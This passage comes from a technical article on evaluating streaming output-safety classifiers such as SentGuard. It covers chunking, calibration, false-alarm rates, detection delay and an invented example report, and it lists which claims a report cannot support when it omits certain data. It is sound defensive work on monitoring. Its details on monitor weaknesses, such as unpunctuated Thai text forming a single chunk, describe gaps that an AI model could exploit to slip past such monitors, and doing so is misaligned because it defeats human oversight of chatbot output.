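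The unit of measurement can also fail, because the program that cuts text into chunks for SentGuard recognises only English and Chinese punctuation. Hindi traditionally ends sentences with a different mark, and Thai generally uses none. A whole Thai answer could become a single chunk, which the application would hold back until the end. A maximum chunk length, such as 30 tokens, prevents this.

Long answers give the classifier more chances to err, and they can also make its scores less accurate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes classifiers that worked on short inputs but failed to generalise to the long ones that Google's Gemini models receive in use. The calibration set therefore needs answers as long as those the application produces.

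Once the classifier is in service, false alarms are much easier to find than misses. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a million answers produce 500 flags, and a small team can read them all. But a random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers might contain no harmful ones. The operator should therefore keep a fixed set of harmful answers with marked onsets and replay it after every update.

### A model report

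The following report describes an invented classifier for a chatbot. The chatbot holds back one chunk and lets users see at most one harmful chunk, so $k = 2$. The false-alarm limit is 0.5% of safe answers in the chatbot's traffic.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | one chunk, 12 tokens on average |
| Splitter | cuts at sentence punctuation, leaves decimals and abbreviations whole, forces a cut after 30 tokens |
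| Onset rule | first chunk that is harmful as it stands; uncertain chunks count as safe |
| Onset labels | two human readers, who agreed to within one chunk on 88% of answers |
| Decision rule | one score above 0.91 |
| Calibration data | 20,000 safe answers from four weeks of English traffic, none used in training |
| Test data | 500 harmful and 13,000 safe answers, separate from the calibration data |
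| Running time | 30 ms per check; first text after 180 ms at 80 tokens per second |
| Prompt shortcut | a request-only baseline detects 14% at the same limit; 71% of 300 matched pairs right |
| Not tested | other languages, reasoning text, answers over 2,000 tokens |

The detection results include every harmful answer, with 95% intervals in brackets for the onset-based figures.

| $k$ | Harmful by step $k$ | Det@k | Detected within $k$ of the onset |
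|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 28% | 50% (46–54%) |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 70% (66–74%) |
| 4 | 64% | 57% | 78% (74–81%) |

At $k = 2$, the classifier flags 8% of the 500 answers prematurely (6–11%), flags 12% late (9–15%), and misses 10% (8–13%). The median delay is 0 chunks, or 9 tokens, excluding premature flags and counting misses as infinite delays. On the 300 answers whose onset comes after the first chunk, prompt detection falls to 63% (58–69%). With one chunk held back, users see nothing harmful in 58% of all harmful answers and at most one harmful chunk in 78%.

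The report gives false alarms separately for each kind of safe answer, and for ordinary answers also by length.

| Safe answers | Number | SFPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all lengths | 10,000 | 0.20% | 0.13–0.31% |
| Ordinary, up to 20 chunks | 5,000 | 0.08% | 0.03–0.21% |
| Ordinary, 21 to 60 chunks | 4,000 | 0.23% | 0.12–0.43% |
| Ordinary, over 60 chunks | 1,000 | 0.70% | 0.3–1.4% |
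| Sensitive but legitimate | 2,000 | 6.0% | 5.0–7.1% |
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9–2.5% |

In this chatbot's traffic, 95% of safe answers are ordinary, 4% are sensitive and 1% are refusals. Weighted by these proportions, the SFPR is 0.45%, which is within the limit. The unweighted SFPR over the 13,000 test answers would be 1.2%, because sensitive answers make up a much larger share of the test than of the traffic.

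The curve shows what another limit would give. Here it is as a table, with the SFPR weighted in the same way.

| SFPR | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 4 | Premature | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 31% | 49% | 58% | 3% | 30% |
| 0.45% | 50% | 70% | 78% | 8% | 10% |
| 1.0% | 54% | 73% | 80% | 11% | 6% |
| 5.0% | 55% | 70% | 74% | 22% | 2% |

For this classifier, a limit above 1% would bring little benefit. It would turn some misses into detections but make many more flags premature.

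If an evaluator leaves something out of such a report, readers should reject the claims that depend on it.

| Missing from the report | Claim that readers can't accept |
|---|---|
| SFPR at the same threshold and decision rule | that the classifier detects harm early without stopping too many safe answers |
| Step and splitter | that "within two steps" means a short stretch of text |
| Onset rule and labels | any claim about delay after the harm begins |
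| Premature share | that a high Det@k comes from recognising harm already in the text |
| Missed share | that a short average delay is typical of all harmful answers |
| Calibration data | that the false-alarm limit will hold in use |
| Kinds and lengths of safe answers | that the SFPR applies to another application |
| Intervals, or the first flag for every answer | that a small lead over another classifier is real |
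| Curve | that the ranking holds at another false-alarm limit |
| Text held back and running time | that users saw no harmful text |
| Checks for the prompt shortcut | that the flags respond to the answer |

Yu and colleagues publish SentGuard's splitter, decision rule, running time and SFPR on each benchmark, which is enough to support their claim that SentGuard usually flags harmful benchmark answers within the first two chunks. They don't publish a curve, so readers can't tell how much it would still catch at the 0.1% false-alarm limit that a busy chatbot might need.
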